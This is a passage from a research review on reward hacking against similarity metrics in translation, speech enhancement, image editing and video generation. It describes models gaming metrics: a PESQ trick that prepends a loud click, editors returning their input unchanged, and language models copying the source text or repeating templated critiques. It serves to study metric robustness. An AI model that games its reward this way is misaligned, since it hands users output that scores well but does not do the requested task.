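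Minimum risk training was unlikely to find this text because it only chooses among candidates to which the translation model already assigns high probability. The training data contained many reviews similar in meaning to the hotel sentence, so the model could easily produce that sentence, but the nonsense text has almost no chance of appearing among 12 candidates. COMET's stability under training therefore depended partly on what the translation model was likely to produce. The nonsense text is easy to detect with chrF, a metric based on shared characters, which gives it a score of 2.7, compared with 21.4 for M2M100. Deguchi and colleagues (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, found a single text that CLIP rates as matching many photographs at least as well as human-written captions.

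### PESQ and the PESQetarian

Metrics that aren't learned can also have such blind spots. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), standardized in 2001, is a hand-designed formula that uses a model of human hearing to compare a recording with a clean reference. The International Telecommunication Union has replaced it with POLQA, but researchers still rank noise-removal software by PESQ.

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained a network to remove noise with PESQ as its only objective. It scored 3.82, compared with 1.97 for the noisy recordings and 2.78 for the same network trained on mean squared error. Ten expert listeners nevertheless rated it worst of all the versions they heard, below the untreated noise, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts. POLQA would have given a warning, since it dropped from 3.11 for the noisy recordings to 1.46.

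A second network was trained to raise PESQ while distorting the signal, much as attack A1 moved an image away from its original under an LPIPS limit. It learned to begin each recording with a click so loud that the speech after it was inaudible. PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings by summing squared sample values. One huge value makes the loudness estimate wrong, so PESQ severely underestimates the remaining differences. The click itself is not counted because a later step multiplies the first sample by zero.

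De Oliveira and colleagues then tried a method without the network, setting the first sample of each noisy recording to 666. The average PESQ score rose to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time. Estimating loudness from a percentile instead of a sum blocks this trick and hardly changes the scores of ordinary recordings. But it doesn't fix PESQ in general, because the PESQetarian had revealed other weaknesses.

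This kind of failure doesn't require a trained network either. When the researchers adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 and POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. The clean recording was the target throughout, but the optimizer's only measure of closeness to it was PESQ.

### Small amounts of PESQ

Engineers usually add PESQ as a minor term alongside a conventional loss. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is safe. Twelve audio experts made pairwise comparisons of the outputs from three versions of one noise-removal system, each with a different weight on PESQ. The last column gives each version's strength in a Bradley-Terry model, scaled so the three add up to 1.

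| Weight on PESQ | PESQ, familiar data | PESQ, unfamiliar data | POLQA, unfamiliar data | Listeners' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 2.98 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 2.26 | 3.13 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 0.095 |

These strengths imply that listeners would prefer the version without PESQ to the medium one about 59% of the time and to the high one about 85% of the time. The smaller amount of PESQ did much less damage than the larger one, but it still didn't help. POLQA, which had exposed the PESQetarian, ranked the medium version first. POLQA works similarly to PESQ, so it may miss some of the same errors, just as DISTS failed to reveal manipulation of LPIPS.

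Researchers commonly report three other scores alongside PESQ, but these are even less useful as checks because their formulas include PESQ, which accounts for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance.

The study also covered a system whose training loss includes a neural network's prediction of PESQ. Adding this term raised the true PESQ score from 3.35 to 3.42 on recordings like those in the system's training data, but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on unfamiliar recordings, because the predictor had learned from a narrow dataset. Listeners again preferred the version without the term.

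### Embedding rewards that improved language models

Other researchers have trained language models on embedding similarity with good results. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to the Italian medical school entrance exam. The model wrote six explanations per question, and training favored those with above-average rewards. The reward combined similarity to a tutor's explanation with points for the correct answer, the required format and visible reasoning.

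Three outside language models then compared the explanations blind. The model trained on embedding similarity reached an Elo rating of 1554, ahead of 1507 for one trained on word overlap (ROUGE) and 1467 for the baseline. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to win rates of about 57% and 62%. The gains are moderate, and no people rated the explanations.

The similarity term has a useful feature:

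$$R_{\text{sim}}=4\left[\cos(v_{\text{gen}},v_{\text{gt}})-\cos(v_{\text{gen}},v_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The vectors are the embeddings of the model's explanation, the tutor's explanation, and an average over random explanations from the dataset. Pappone and colleagues subtracted the second cosine because all explanations resemble one another, but it should also penalize universal texts. Suppose the tutors' explanations have embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of length one, with average $m$, and the model always gives the same answer, with embedding $g$. If $m$ is also the average used for $v_{\text{ref}}$, the mean reward, apart from the factor of 4, is

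$$\frac1n\sum_i\left(\langle g,u_i\rangle-\frac{\langle g,m\rangle}{\|m\|}\right)=\langle g,m\rangle\left(1-\frac{1}{\|m\|}\right)$$

Since $\|m\|$ is at most 1, this term can't be positive for any text that resembles the average explanation even slightly, so an equivalent of the hotel sentence would gain nothing from it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an embedding reward to improve a model's Tibetan. After a short round of ordinary training, the model was rewarded for similarity to a reference above a threshold, plus a point for not mixing languages. In translation between Tibetan and Chinese, similarity to the references rose from 0.56 to 0.72. This is weak evidence of improvement because the model had trained on that kind of score, a problem that *Adding Chocolate to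 Mint* (2025) calls metric interference. But BLEU, which was not part of the reward, also rose, from 0.40 to 0.45.

Ordinary training on all the data produced better translations than the embedding reward did, with a BLEU score of 0.60, and a language model judge preferred them. But the model trained with the embedding reward kept more of its Chinese reading ability and wrote headlines that the judge preferred.

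The case for embedding similarity as the only reward is much weaker. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to match a stronger model's answers on five simple tasks. The main evidence of success is that the reward went up. On a task that required copying a text exactly, the average reward leveled off between 0.6 and 0.8. A perfect copy earns 1, so many copies must have been wrong. On another task, the model settled on a nearly fixed way of turning positive sentences negative. Plashchinsky acknowledges that generic or templated answers can exploit the reward.

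### What the successful cases had in common

The successful models were optimized only lightly. Pappone and colleagues stopped after 1,000 steps and penalized drift from the starting model. The Tibetan model made one pass through its data, at a learning rate 40 times lower than in ordinary training. It was trained to increase embedding similarity but reached only 0.72, while ordinary training, which didn't target that score, reached 0.83. Training that stops so far below an achievable score puts little pressure on a model to exploit errors in the metric. By contrast, BLEURT peaked only after 5,750 steps in the English-German experiment. Early in that run, Yan and colleagues saw COMET improve along with BLEURT, although BLEU and BERTScore were already falling.

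A low learning rate and a drift penalty probably aren't enough by themselves, however. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models with the same low learning rate and a drift penalty, and rewarded them with scores from MetricX, a learned metric that can compare a translation with the source sentence. In some languages, models trained on such scores alone copied the source, since a copy matches it perfectly.

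There is less evidence that the threshold helped. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test the reward without it. In the Tibetan experiment, the threshold removed the reward for poor outputs, which keeps the model from learning from meaningless differences among them. But a universal translation scores high, so it would pass the threshold. The thresholds that Morris and colleagues set worked under different conditions, limiting a search that could only swap synonyms.

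The best evidence supports adding a second signal that measures something the metric does not. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained on BLEU and embedding similarity together, removing the language check cut the final similarity from 0.62 to 0.23, and the model often mixed Tibetan with Chinese. But adding BLEU to the embedding reward and language check lowered similarity from 0.72 to 0.62. Pappone and colleagues also saw no gain from adding ROUGE. Word-level information had helped to prevent the collapse under BLEURT, but these models already had other checks, and BLEU and ROUGE also penalize good paraphrases.

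Liu and colleagues added a score for how well the words of the source and the translation correspond, which penalizes missing and invented content. Because that score also rewards copied words and does not account for the output's language, they also had to give the minimum reward to any output in the wrong language and remove mixed-in foreign words before scoring the correspondence. The resulting models outperformed a strong earlier model across 1,414 language pairs.

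*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar series of repairs. Its model had to write critiques resembling those of human reviewers. When the reward measured how many of the reviewers' points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also penalized irrelevant points worked at first, but with longer training the model began repeating the same critique. The researchers then instructed the similarity judge to look for repetition before scoring.

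## 2025: Image metrics built on adversarially trained CLIP and DINO encoders

R-LPIPS and LipSim resisted small attacks somewhat better than earlier metrics, but both performed much worse than DreamSim on unaltered images. In February 2025, Croce and colleagues avoided most of this drop in performance. They retrained CLIP and DINO to resist small changes, using methods developed for other purposes, and compared images by the resulting embeddings. The new metrics were far more robust than R-LPIPS and LipSim, and they agreed with people more often than the original encoders did. They also ran a test in which an optimizer could redraw almost the whole image, which is closer to what happens when a similarity metric is used as a constraint.

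### Two ways to retrain an encoder

The older method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), uses class labels. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding $\phi(x)$ with the embeddings of captions, each made of "A photo of" and the name of a class. Let $f_k(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the caption for class $k$, and let $y$ be the correct class. TeCoA minimizes

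$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}$$

The inner search looks for the small change $\delta$ that most reduces the probability of the correct answer, and training adjusts the image encoder to withstand it.

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) needs no labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and train the new one to give an altered image the embedding that the original image used to have:

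$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

FARE was designed to avoid two problems with TeCoA. First, TeCoA trains on the captions of the ImageNet classes, which can distort the embeddings of everything else. Second, it trains with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so it may change the lengths arbitrarily and harm programs that use the raw embedding. Only the first problem matters for a metric based on cosine similarity.

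The FARE loss limits how far the new metric can depart from the old one. Suppose training brings the loss for two photographs $x$ and $y$ down to at most $c^2$. One of the allowed changes is $\delta=0$, so $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x+\delta)$ are both within $c$ of $\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le 2c$$

$$\Big|\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2-\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(y)\|_2\Big|\le 2c$$

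The first line limits the false differences that a small change can cause. The second means the new encoder keeps CLIP's distances between unaltered photographs, including the wrong ones. For example, if CLIP gives two plainly different photographs nearly the same embedding, successful FARE training preserves that mistake.

Croce and colleagues retrained three CLIP encoders with each method, making two passes through ImageNet with images altered by at most 4 steps out of 255 per color value. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that such retraining of a larger CLIP encoder takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train it originally. DINO has no text encoder, so only FARE can be used to retrain it.

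### Results on NIGHTS

The second column gives agreement with people on the NIGHTS triplets, and the third gives that agreement after an attacker changes each color value of the reference image by at most 4 steps out of 255.

| Metric | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| Best robust CLIP | 95.0% | 87.2% |

The last row is a TeCoA encoder with a convolutional design, ConvNeXt, that Croce and colleagues also fine-tuned on the human judgments in NIGHTS. The fine-tuning used only unaltered images, yet it raised robust accuracy from 81.9% to 87.2%. They speculate that it reduced the influence of the remaining fragile features. It may also have helped by pushing the two distances in each triplet apart, which leaves the attacker a larger difference to overcome.

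The comparison slightly favors the CLIP encoder, which was trained on changes of this kind and size. LipSim instead limits changes by their Euclidean length. But when Croce and colleagues used attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 3, the CLIP encoder still scored 84.5%, compared with 53.1% for LipSim.

LipSim is the only metric in the table with a mathematical guarantee. The 87.2% has no such guarantee, so a better attack could still lower it. Croce and colleagues checked for gradient masking, which had made some earlier defenses look more robust than they were. For a FARE encoder, robust accuracy stayed at 74.3% when they increased the attack from 100 steps to 1,000, and an attack that doesn't use gradients caused no further errors, so the robustness to small changes looks real.

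### Why robustness improved agreement with people

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Here it lowered accuracy when the encoders classified images, but not when they compared them. The table shows results on unaltered images for the ConvNeXt encoders before any fine-tuning on NIGHTS. THINGS is the odd-one-out dataset, where guessing scores 33.3%.

| Encoder | NIGHTS | BAPPS | THINGS | Classification, average of 13 datasets |
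|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 68.2% | 50.7% | 71.6% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.0% | 51.2% | 60.2% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 74.1% | 48.1% | 56.2% |

Every CLIP encoder tested gained between 3 and 7 points on NIGHTS with either method. DINO, which was better to begin with, gained only 0.7 points.

This is puzzling for FARE, because it trains the encoder to reproduce the original embeddings. If the loss had reached zero, the new encoder would have ranked every unaltered triplet exactly as CLIP does. The improvement must therefore come from the parts of the embedding that FARE did not preserve.

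A simple model shows which parts those might be. Suppose that one feature of the original encoder is always +1 or −1 on unaltered photographs, and that an attacker can shift it by up to $a$. The new encoder multiplies this feature by a factor $k$ between 0 and 1. Its largest error is then

$$(1-k)+ka=1-k(1-a)$$

The error is smallest at $k=1$ if $a$ is less than 1, so training keeps the feature, and at $k=0$ if $a$ is greater than 1, so training removes it. FARE would therefore drop the features that an invisible change can reverse. People presumably don't rely on such features when they compare pictures, so dropping them should improve agreement with human judgments.

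Croce and colleagues propose much the same explanation. They add that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape and less on texture, as people do. They do not test this directly and leave it to future work.

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on whether the encoder has been fine-tuned on human judgments. After fine-tuning on NIGHTS, the ordinary ConvNeXt encoder scored 95.4% on that dataset, slightly above the 95.3% for FARE and 95.0% for TeCoA. Fine-tuning had apparently corrected most of what adversarial training corrects. On BAPPS, which none of these encoders were trained on, the robust ones still led by more than 3 points. For an engineer who already has suitable human judgments, robustness may add little agreement with them, but it also reduces agreement remarkably little.

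### Where the robustness ends

The robust encoders did much worse under attack on BAPPS. With the same perturbation limit of 4/255, the best encoder got 30.2% of triplets right, compared with about 50% for random guessing. R-LPIPS, which was trained on BAPPS, scored 7.0%.

BAPPS is probably harder because both versions in a triplet are damaged copies of the same patch, so the attacker often has to close only a small gap between their distances from the original. For the TeCoA encoder without NIGHTS fine-tuning, robust accuracy ranged from 45.2% on distortions made by neural networks to 11.3% on frames that software had inserted into videos. Croce and colleagues also enlarged the patches from 64 × 64 to 224 × 224 pixels before attacking them, which gave the attacker about 12 times as many values to change.

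A newer metric, *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026), has been more robust on BAPPS, although in a different test. It uses a small network to combine hand-designed maps of structure, color, texture and local detail. Its adversarial training leaves half of each batch of images unaltered as "anchors" and alters the others to raise their quality scores. The loss penalizes an altered image if its score rises above that of the nearest anchor that people rated higher, or falls below that of the nearest one they rated lower. This avoids having to estimate how much the alteration reduced the image's quality.

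When attacks could change pixel values by up to 8 steps out of 255, BiRQA scored 56.1% under the most effective of seven attacks, compared with 78.2% on unaltered images. LPIPS fell from 74.2% to 10.2%, and a version of LPIPS with ordinary adversarial training fell from 72.8% to 29.8%. These figures aren't comparable with those for robust CLIP, because Gushchin and colleagues altered the damaged images and left the references unchanged. Their training targets an error that matters for stay-close constraints, in which a damaged image's score is raised and the difference goes undetected, but it covers only small changes.

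Larger changes drive the robust accuracy of the CLIP encoders to zero. Croce and colleagues present this as a check that their attack works, and it would happen to a perfect metric too. With a large enough budget, the attacker can turn the reference into a copy of the version that people rejected. The metric would then correctly rate that version as closer, but the test would count this as an error. A robust accuracy test is informative only while the changes are too small to affect what people would answer, and an optimizer under a stay-close constraint is often not limited to changes that small.

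High scores on NIGHTS also carry over poorly to other tasks. Croce and colleagues tested how well each encoder finds other photographs of the same landmark. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS lowered the FARE encoder's score (mean average precision) from 42.2 to 34.6 on Oxford landmarks and from 64.1 to 57.8 on Paris landmarks. It raised the TeCoA encoder's scores slightly, to 36.1 and 59.0, but the FARE encoder without fine-tuning still scored higher on both. That encoder was also the better choice for the content filter, recognizing 75.0% of altered unsafe images, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP and 5.4% for DreamSim.

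### Feature inversion

The attacks so far started from a photograph and made small changes. Feature inversion starts from almost nothing and tries to find an image that the encoder rates as identical to a given photograph $x$:

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\;\cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}),\phi(x)\big)$$

Croce and colleagues started from a grey image with faint noise and followed the gradient for 500 steps. The optimization used the photograph's embedding but not the photograph itself. They limited the total change to a Euclidean length of 100, which is 33 times the limit in their NIGHTS attacks and enough to move every color value by about a quarter of its range.

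The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP. With the robust CLIP encoders, an embedding of only 640 numbers was enough to recover a recognizable version of the photograph, with the right subject, roughly the right colors and layout, and sometimes small lettering. Robust DINO also gave recognizable images, though often with a pattern of square patches.

Croce and colleagues measured the difference by inverting the embeddings of 100 photographs and using other encoders to compare the results with the originals. The table gives average cosine similarities.

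| Encoder used for the inversion | Similarity by that encoder | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| CLIP with FARE | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| DINO with FARE | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Every encoder gave its own inversions a nearly perfect score, so that score can't distinguish noise from a good reconstruction. The most useful comparisons are between the CLIP and DINO families, which learned from different data in different ways. In these comparisons the robust encoders did much better, but their scores of 0.43 and 0.49 are still far from 1. The table also has no scores for pairs of unrelated photographs, which would show how much similarity these numbers represent.

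A plain gradient search can find an image of noise that has a similarity of 0.99 to a photograph under ordinary CLIP. Such an image would pass almost any constraint that uses CLIP to keep images close to a reference. The bounded attacks had shown only that CLIP can give low similarity to images that look alike, but inversion shows that it can also give very high similarity to images that look nothing alike.

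The robust encoders produced good images, but this shows only that these particular searches succeeded. Other images with the same embedding may look nothing like the photograph, and one such image would be enough to prove that the constraint can fail. Croce and colleagues repeated the inversion with different starting noise and got variants that were slightly shifted or mirrored, which they take as a sign that the metric is insensitive to the same changes that people ignore. But in an image editor, mirroring a street sign or a medical scan would be a serious error, and this metric would not detect it.

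The starting point also makes the test easier. A 640-number embedding normalized to a fixed length can vary in 639 independent ways, while a 224 × 224 color image can vary in 150,528. At any image, a tiny change in at least 149,889 independent directions therefore leaves the embedding the same, to first order. In the terms of the 2019 analysis, the Hessian of the squared distance has at least that many zero eigenvalues at the original photograph. This holds for both the robust encoders and ordinary CLIP, and adversarial training can only change which directions these are.

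A gradient step changes an image only in directions that affect its similarity score. Features the encoder is insensitive to therefore stay roughly as they were in the starting image, which here was plain grey. Starting from an unrelated photograph would be a stricter test, because parts of that photograph might remain in the final image without lowering its score.

An optimizer with a separate objective, as in attack A1, is a greater threat because it can improve its score by moving in exactly the directions the encoder is insensitive to. Inversion optimizes only for similarity, so it can't show how far a robust encoder would let an image drift under a competing objective. Croce and colleagues didn't run a test like A1. They also didn't ask people to judge the inverted images, although Feather and colleagues had done so with similar images in 2023.

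Inversion also works better with robust encoders when text is involved. Croce and colleagues searched for images that matched a caption and again got noise from ordinary CLIP and recognizable pictures from the robust encoders. When they averaged over 32 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, much as E-LPIPS does, even ordinary CLIP produced interpretable pictures, though with more noise. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that robust text encoders similarly allow better reconstructions of a text from its embedding.

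### Whether the target really appears

A recognizable picture is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in similarity reflects real content. Yang and Zhou (2026) measured this for images optimized toward a caption in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* They assigned each ImageNet photograph a random target class, then changed the photograph to make it more similar to the target's caption and less similar to its own. A separate classifier, not used in the optimization, then judged whether the target had appeared.

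Their evidence score is the increase in the classifier's preference for the target, minus the average increase for 16 other randomly chosen classes. For comparison, blending photographs half and half with a real picture of the target gave a score of 5.37. The results below are for changes of up to 64 steps out of 255.

| Encoder | Similarity to the target caption | Evidence score | Target among the classifier's top five |
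|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| CLIP with FARE | 0.38 | 3.40 | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 0.32 | 5.24 | 29.3% |

CLIP gave the highest similarity, but its images contained the least evidence of the target. The robust encoders and two other adversarially trained versions of CLIP did far better, but none matched the half-and-half blend. TeCoA came so close that Yang and Zhou call its result inconclusive, since a second measurement of the blend gave 4.65. Every encoder's evidence score was below 0.4 at 4 steps out of 255, the usual budget in robustness tests.

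The classifier is also a neural network and could have been fooled. Earlier research had found that attacks designed on adversarially trained networks transfer especially well to other networks, so some of the evidence for FARE and TeCoA may reflect errors that the encoder and the classifier share. Only a test with human viewers could determine whether it does, and Yang and Zhou did not run one.

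Within each robust encoder, the images whose similarity rose most also tended to show more evidence of the target, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlation was about zero. But when Yang and Zhou replaced their 20-step attack with a 100-step attack, which raised similarity further, the evidence score fell in five of six comparisons. For FARE at the largest budget, similarity rose from 0.38 to 0.54 while the evidence score dropped from 3.38 to 2.99.

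## 2025 to 2026: Similarity rewards in image editing and video generation

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model that generates images, rather than a single image as feature inversion does. When researchers added similarity to the reward for image-editing models, several learned to return the original image almost unchanged.

### How reinforcement learning trains an editor

An editor takes a picture and an instruction and generates a new picture from random noise, so the same request gives a different result each time. One common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), repeats four steps:

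1. Generate a group of candidate edits, often 16, for the same picture and instruction.
2. Give each candidate a reward $R_i$.
3. Compare it with the group's average reward $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, which gives $A_i=(R_i-\bar R)/\sigma_R$.
4. Adjust the editor so that candidates with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely.

Training uses only the differences in score between candidates in the same group. If a judge gives all 16 candidates the same mark for following the instruction, a tiny difference in similarity determines which ones the editor learns from.

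The judge is usually a vision-language model that is given both pictures and the instruction. Such judges tend to miss small changes outside the region to be edited. In *CoCoEdit*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on FLUX.1 Kontext, an openly available editor. Training it with Edit-R1, a method that relies on this kind of judge, raised its editing score from 6.29 to 7.11 out of 10. But outside the region to be edited, PSNR fell from 24.2 to 19.0 decibels, which means the squared pixel error roughly tripled. Human viewers ranked the retrained editor below the original. A similarity term in the reward should prevent these unwanted changes.

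### An editor that returned its input

In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) wanted an editor that could place a product in a new scene without garbling its label. They generated product pictures with known text and retrained Qwen-Image-Edit, another open editor, first on example edits and then by reinforcement learning. For one version of the reward, they cut the product out of both pictures and compared the cutouts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from SigLIP-2, an image-and-text network similar to CLIP. This comparison ignored the background, so the editor should have been free to change it.

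The last four rows are marks out of 10 from a language model, GPT-5.1.

| | Original editor | SigLIP-2 reward | Caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text errors (lower is better) | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DINO similarity of the product | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| Product consistency | 8.46 | 9.09 | 8.89 |
| Text fidelity | 7.60 | 9.21 | 8.89 |
| Aesthetics | 8.25 | 5.39 | 8.34 |
| Overall | 8.10 | 7.90 | 8.71 |

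With the SigLIP-2 reward, the editor learned to copy its input instead of editing it. Every similarity metric improved, including DINO, which was not part of the reward. Only the aesthetics score, which also covers instruction following, collapsed. Training on example edits can't explain the collapse, because the score was still 8.16 after that stage alone.

Siniukov and colleagues manipulated LPIPS, but the manipulation was detectable with PSNR and SSIM. No second similarity metric could detect copying here, because a copy does resemble the original.

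A realistic edit scores lower on similarity than a copy, because new lighting or a new angle changes how the product looks, and the similarity term gives no reward for following the instruction. In principle, a perfect edit could have matched the copy's score by placing the unchanged product in a new scene.

The caption reward in the last column avoided the collapse. A vision-language model describes the product in the edited picture, and the reward is the similarity between the embeddings of this description and the original description. A separate reward checks the spelling of the text on the label. An untouched copy should still score very well on both, so the loophole remains. The incentive to use it is probably weaker, because a caption for a bottle reads much the same in daylight and in lamplight, so a good edit scores almost as well as a copy.

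The same insensitivity means the caption reward can miss real damage, such as a slightly redrawn logo. DINO similarity was lower with the caption reward than with the SigLIP-2 reward, which is consistent with such damage, but new lighting would also lower it. Distinguishing damage from new lighting would require human viewers, and Khanna and colleagues relied on automatic measures.

### Why a weighted sum rewards copying

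In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem without using embeddings. Their system, FIRM, trains a vision-language model to give two scores from 1 to 5, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Execution, $E$, measures whether the editor followed the instruction, and consistency, $C$, measures whether everything else stayed the same. They first used the average, $0.5E+0.5C$, as the reward, and the editor soon produced near-copies of its input.

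Some invented marks show why:

| Output | $E$ | $C$ | $0.5E+0.5C$ | $0.6E+0.4C$ | $E(0.6+0.4C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rough edit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Fair edit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Good edit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The good edit wins under all three formulas, so copying isn't the best possible strategy even under the plain average. It is just much easier than making a good edit, and it beats the rough and fair ones. With a weight of $w$ on execution, an edit beats the copy only if

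$$wE>(1-w)(1-C)$$

At equal weights, the gain in execution has to exceed the loss in consistency. Raising $w$ to 0.6 lowers the required gain by a third, so the fair edit meets the requirement but the rough one does not.

The remedy, which Zhao and colleagues call consistency-modulated execution, is the product in the last column. A copy now earns nothing. An increase in $C$ is worth $0.4E$ per unit, so consistency pays only once the editor has carried out some of the instruction, while an increase in $E$ is always worth at least 0.6 per unit. They trained a version of Qwen-Image-Edit with each formula and tested it on a standard benchmark with marks out of 10:

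| Reward | Following the instruction | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| $0.5E+0.5C$ | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| $0.6E+0.4C$ | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| $E(0.6+0.4C)$ | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

The editing model that had almost stopped editing scored highest on visual quality, presumably because an unedited photograph looks natural. Neither an image quality check nor a second similarity metric would therefore have revealed the problem.

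The product formula is better at preventing copying than at protecting the original. An edit that follows the instruction perfectly but ruins everything else earns 0.6, while one that follows it halfway and ruins nothing earns 0.5. If preservation is essential, an engineer would need a separate limit on $C$. The formula also depends on an accurate $E$. On a test set, FIRM's execution marks differed from human marks by an average of 0.53 points on the five-point scale. If the critic mistakenly gave an untouched copy an $E$ of 0.5, the copy would earn 0.5 and again beat the fair edit.

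### Copying is not a blind spot

An editor that copies its input trivially satisfies the similarity metric. The score is accurate, but the objective rewards more similarity than the user wants. This differs from exploiting a blind spot in the metric, where the score itself is wrong, as with Attack A1 on LPIPS and the hotel sentence on BLEURT.

The two failures need different fixes. A more accurate metric would have fewer blind spots, but it would still give a copy the highest score. It could even increase the incentive to copy, because a sensitive metric also penalizes the small side effects of a genuine edit.

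Wu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that copying doesn't require a faulty network, since their similarity reward contains no network. It averages PSNR and SSIM over the part of the picture outside a mask, which marks the region to be edited. When this reward and a vision-language judge each had half the weight, PSNR climbed quickly, the editing score dropped, and the editor ended up making no edits. They say this happened because the pixel measures respond to much finer differences than the judge does.

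An editor regenerates the whole picture, so every attempted edit risks changing pixels elsewhere. The safest way to keep those pixels unchanged is to do very little, even though the mask should have kept the requested edit itself from lowering the similarity reward.

Cutting the weight on similarity to 0.2 made training more stable. Wu and colleagues also added two penalties that use the mask. With $d_{\text{out}}$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ for the distance from the original outside and inside the mask, the penalties are

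$$L^+=\max(0,\;d_{\text{out}}-\tau^+),\qquad L^-=\max(0,\;\tau^--d_{\text{in}})$$

The first penalty applies mainly to high-reward candidates and penalizes changes outside the mask beyond a tolerance $\tau^+$. The second applies mainly to low-reward candidates and penalizes too little change inside the mask. Much like a hard limit, the first penalty gives no further reward for similarity once the output is within the tolerance. It still often led to insufficient edits when used without the second.

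With both penalties, Qwen-Image-Edit's editing score rose from 7.56 to 7.75 and its PSNR from 19.5 to 22.3. Viewers who ranked four versions of the editor gave this one an average rank of 1.4, compared with 2.7 for the original. LPIPS and DINO, which were not part of the reward, also improved. Copying the input image would improve them too, so the editing score and the human ranking are better evidence.

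A region-limited reward suits local edits, but turning a photograph into a watercolor leaves no region unedited, and a new object's shadow may need to fall outside the mask. Wu and colleagues left global edits out of the training data, but the retrained editors still handled them about as well as before.

The best example of a blind spot comes from text-to-image generators, which have no original to copy. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one on several rewards, including predicted human preference and the presence of the requested objects. Under every reward, the generator produced structural errors such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

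Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models could detect such errors, using 202 pairs of images in which only one image had them. HPS, the human preference model used in training, scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance. The best of eight existing models reached 68%, with ties counted as half. They then built a detector by tuning the instructions of a vision-language model on about 200 images, and it reached 80%. Adding this detector to the HPS reward raised the generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetics score from 0.61 to 0.55.

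The failures in ProductConsistency, FIRM and CoCoEdit were all cases of copying. SigLIP-2 and FIRM's critic may still have blind spots, but these experiments were unlikely to reveal them, because once copying gets nearly the full similarity score, exploiting a blind spot can add almost nothing.

### Frozen faces in video

Programs that turn a photograph into a video often change the person's face until it looks like someone else's, especially when the face is small. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, tried to prevent this with a reward from ArcFace, a face recognition network that gives photographs of the same person similar embeddings. They backpropagated the reward through the last four steps of video generation instead of comparing groups of candidates.

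Rewarding face similarity alone produced stiff faces that kept the expression from the input photograph, even when the prompt asked the person to open their eyes. To guard against this, the full method compares each generated frame with the faces in all frames of a real video, rather than with a single image. It also uses KL regularization, which penalizes the model for moving away from the original model's predictions.

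The table shows results for the video model Wan 2.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each video was "over-optimized", meaning that the face was unnaturally rigid.

| Version | Face similarity to the input | Judged over-optimized |
|---|---|---|
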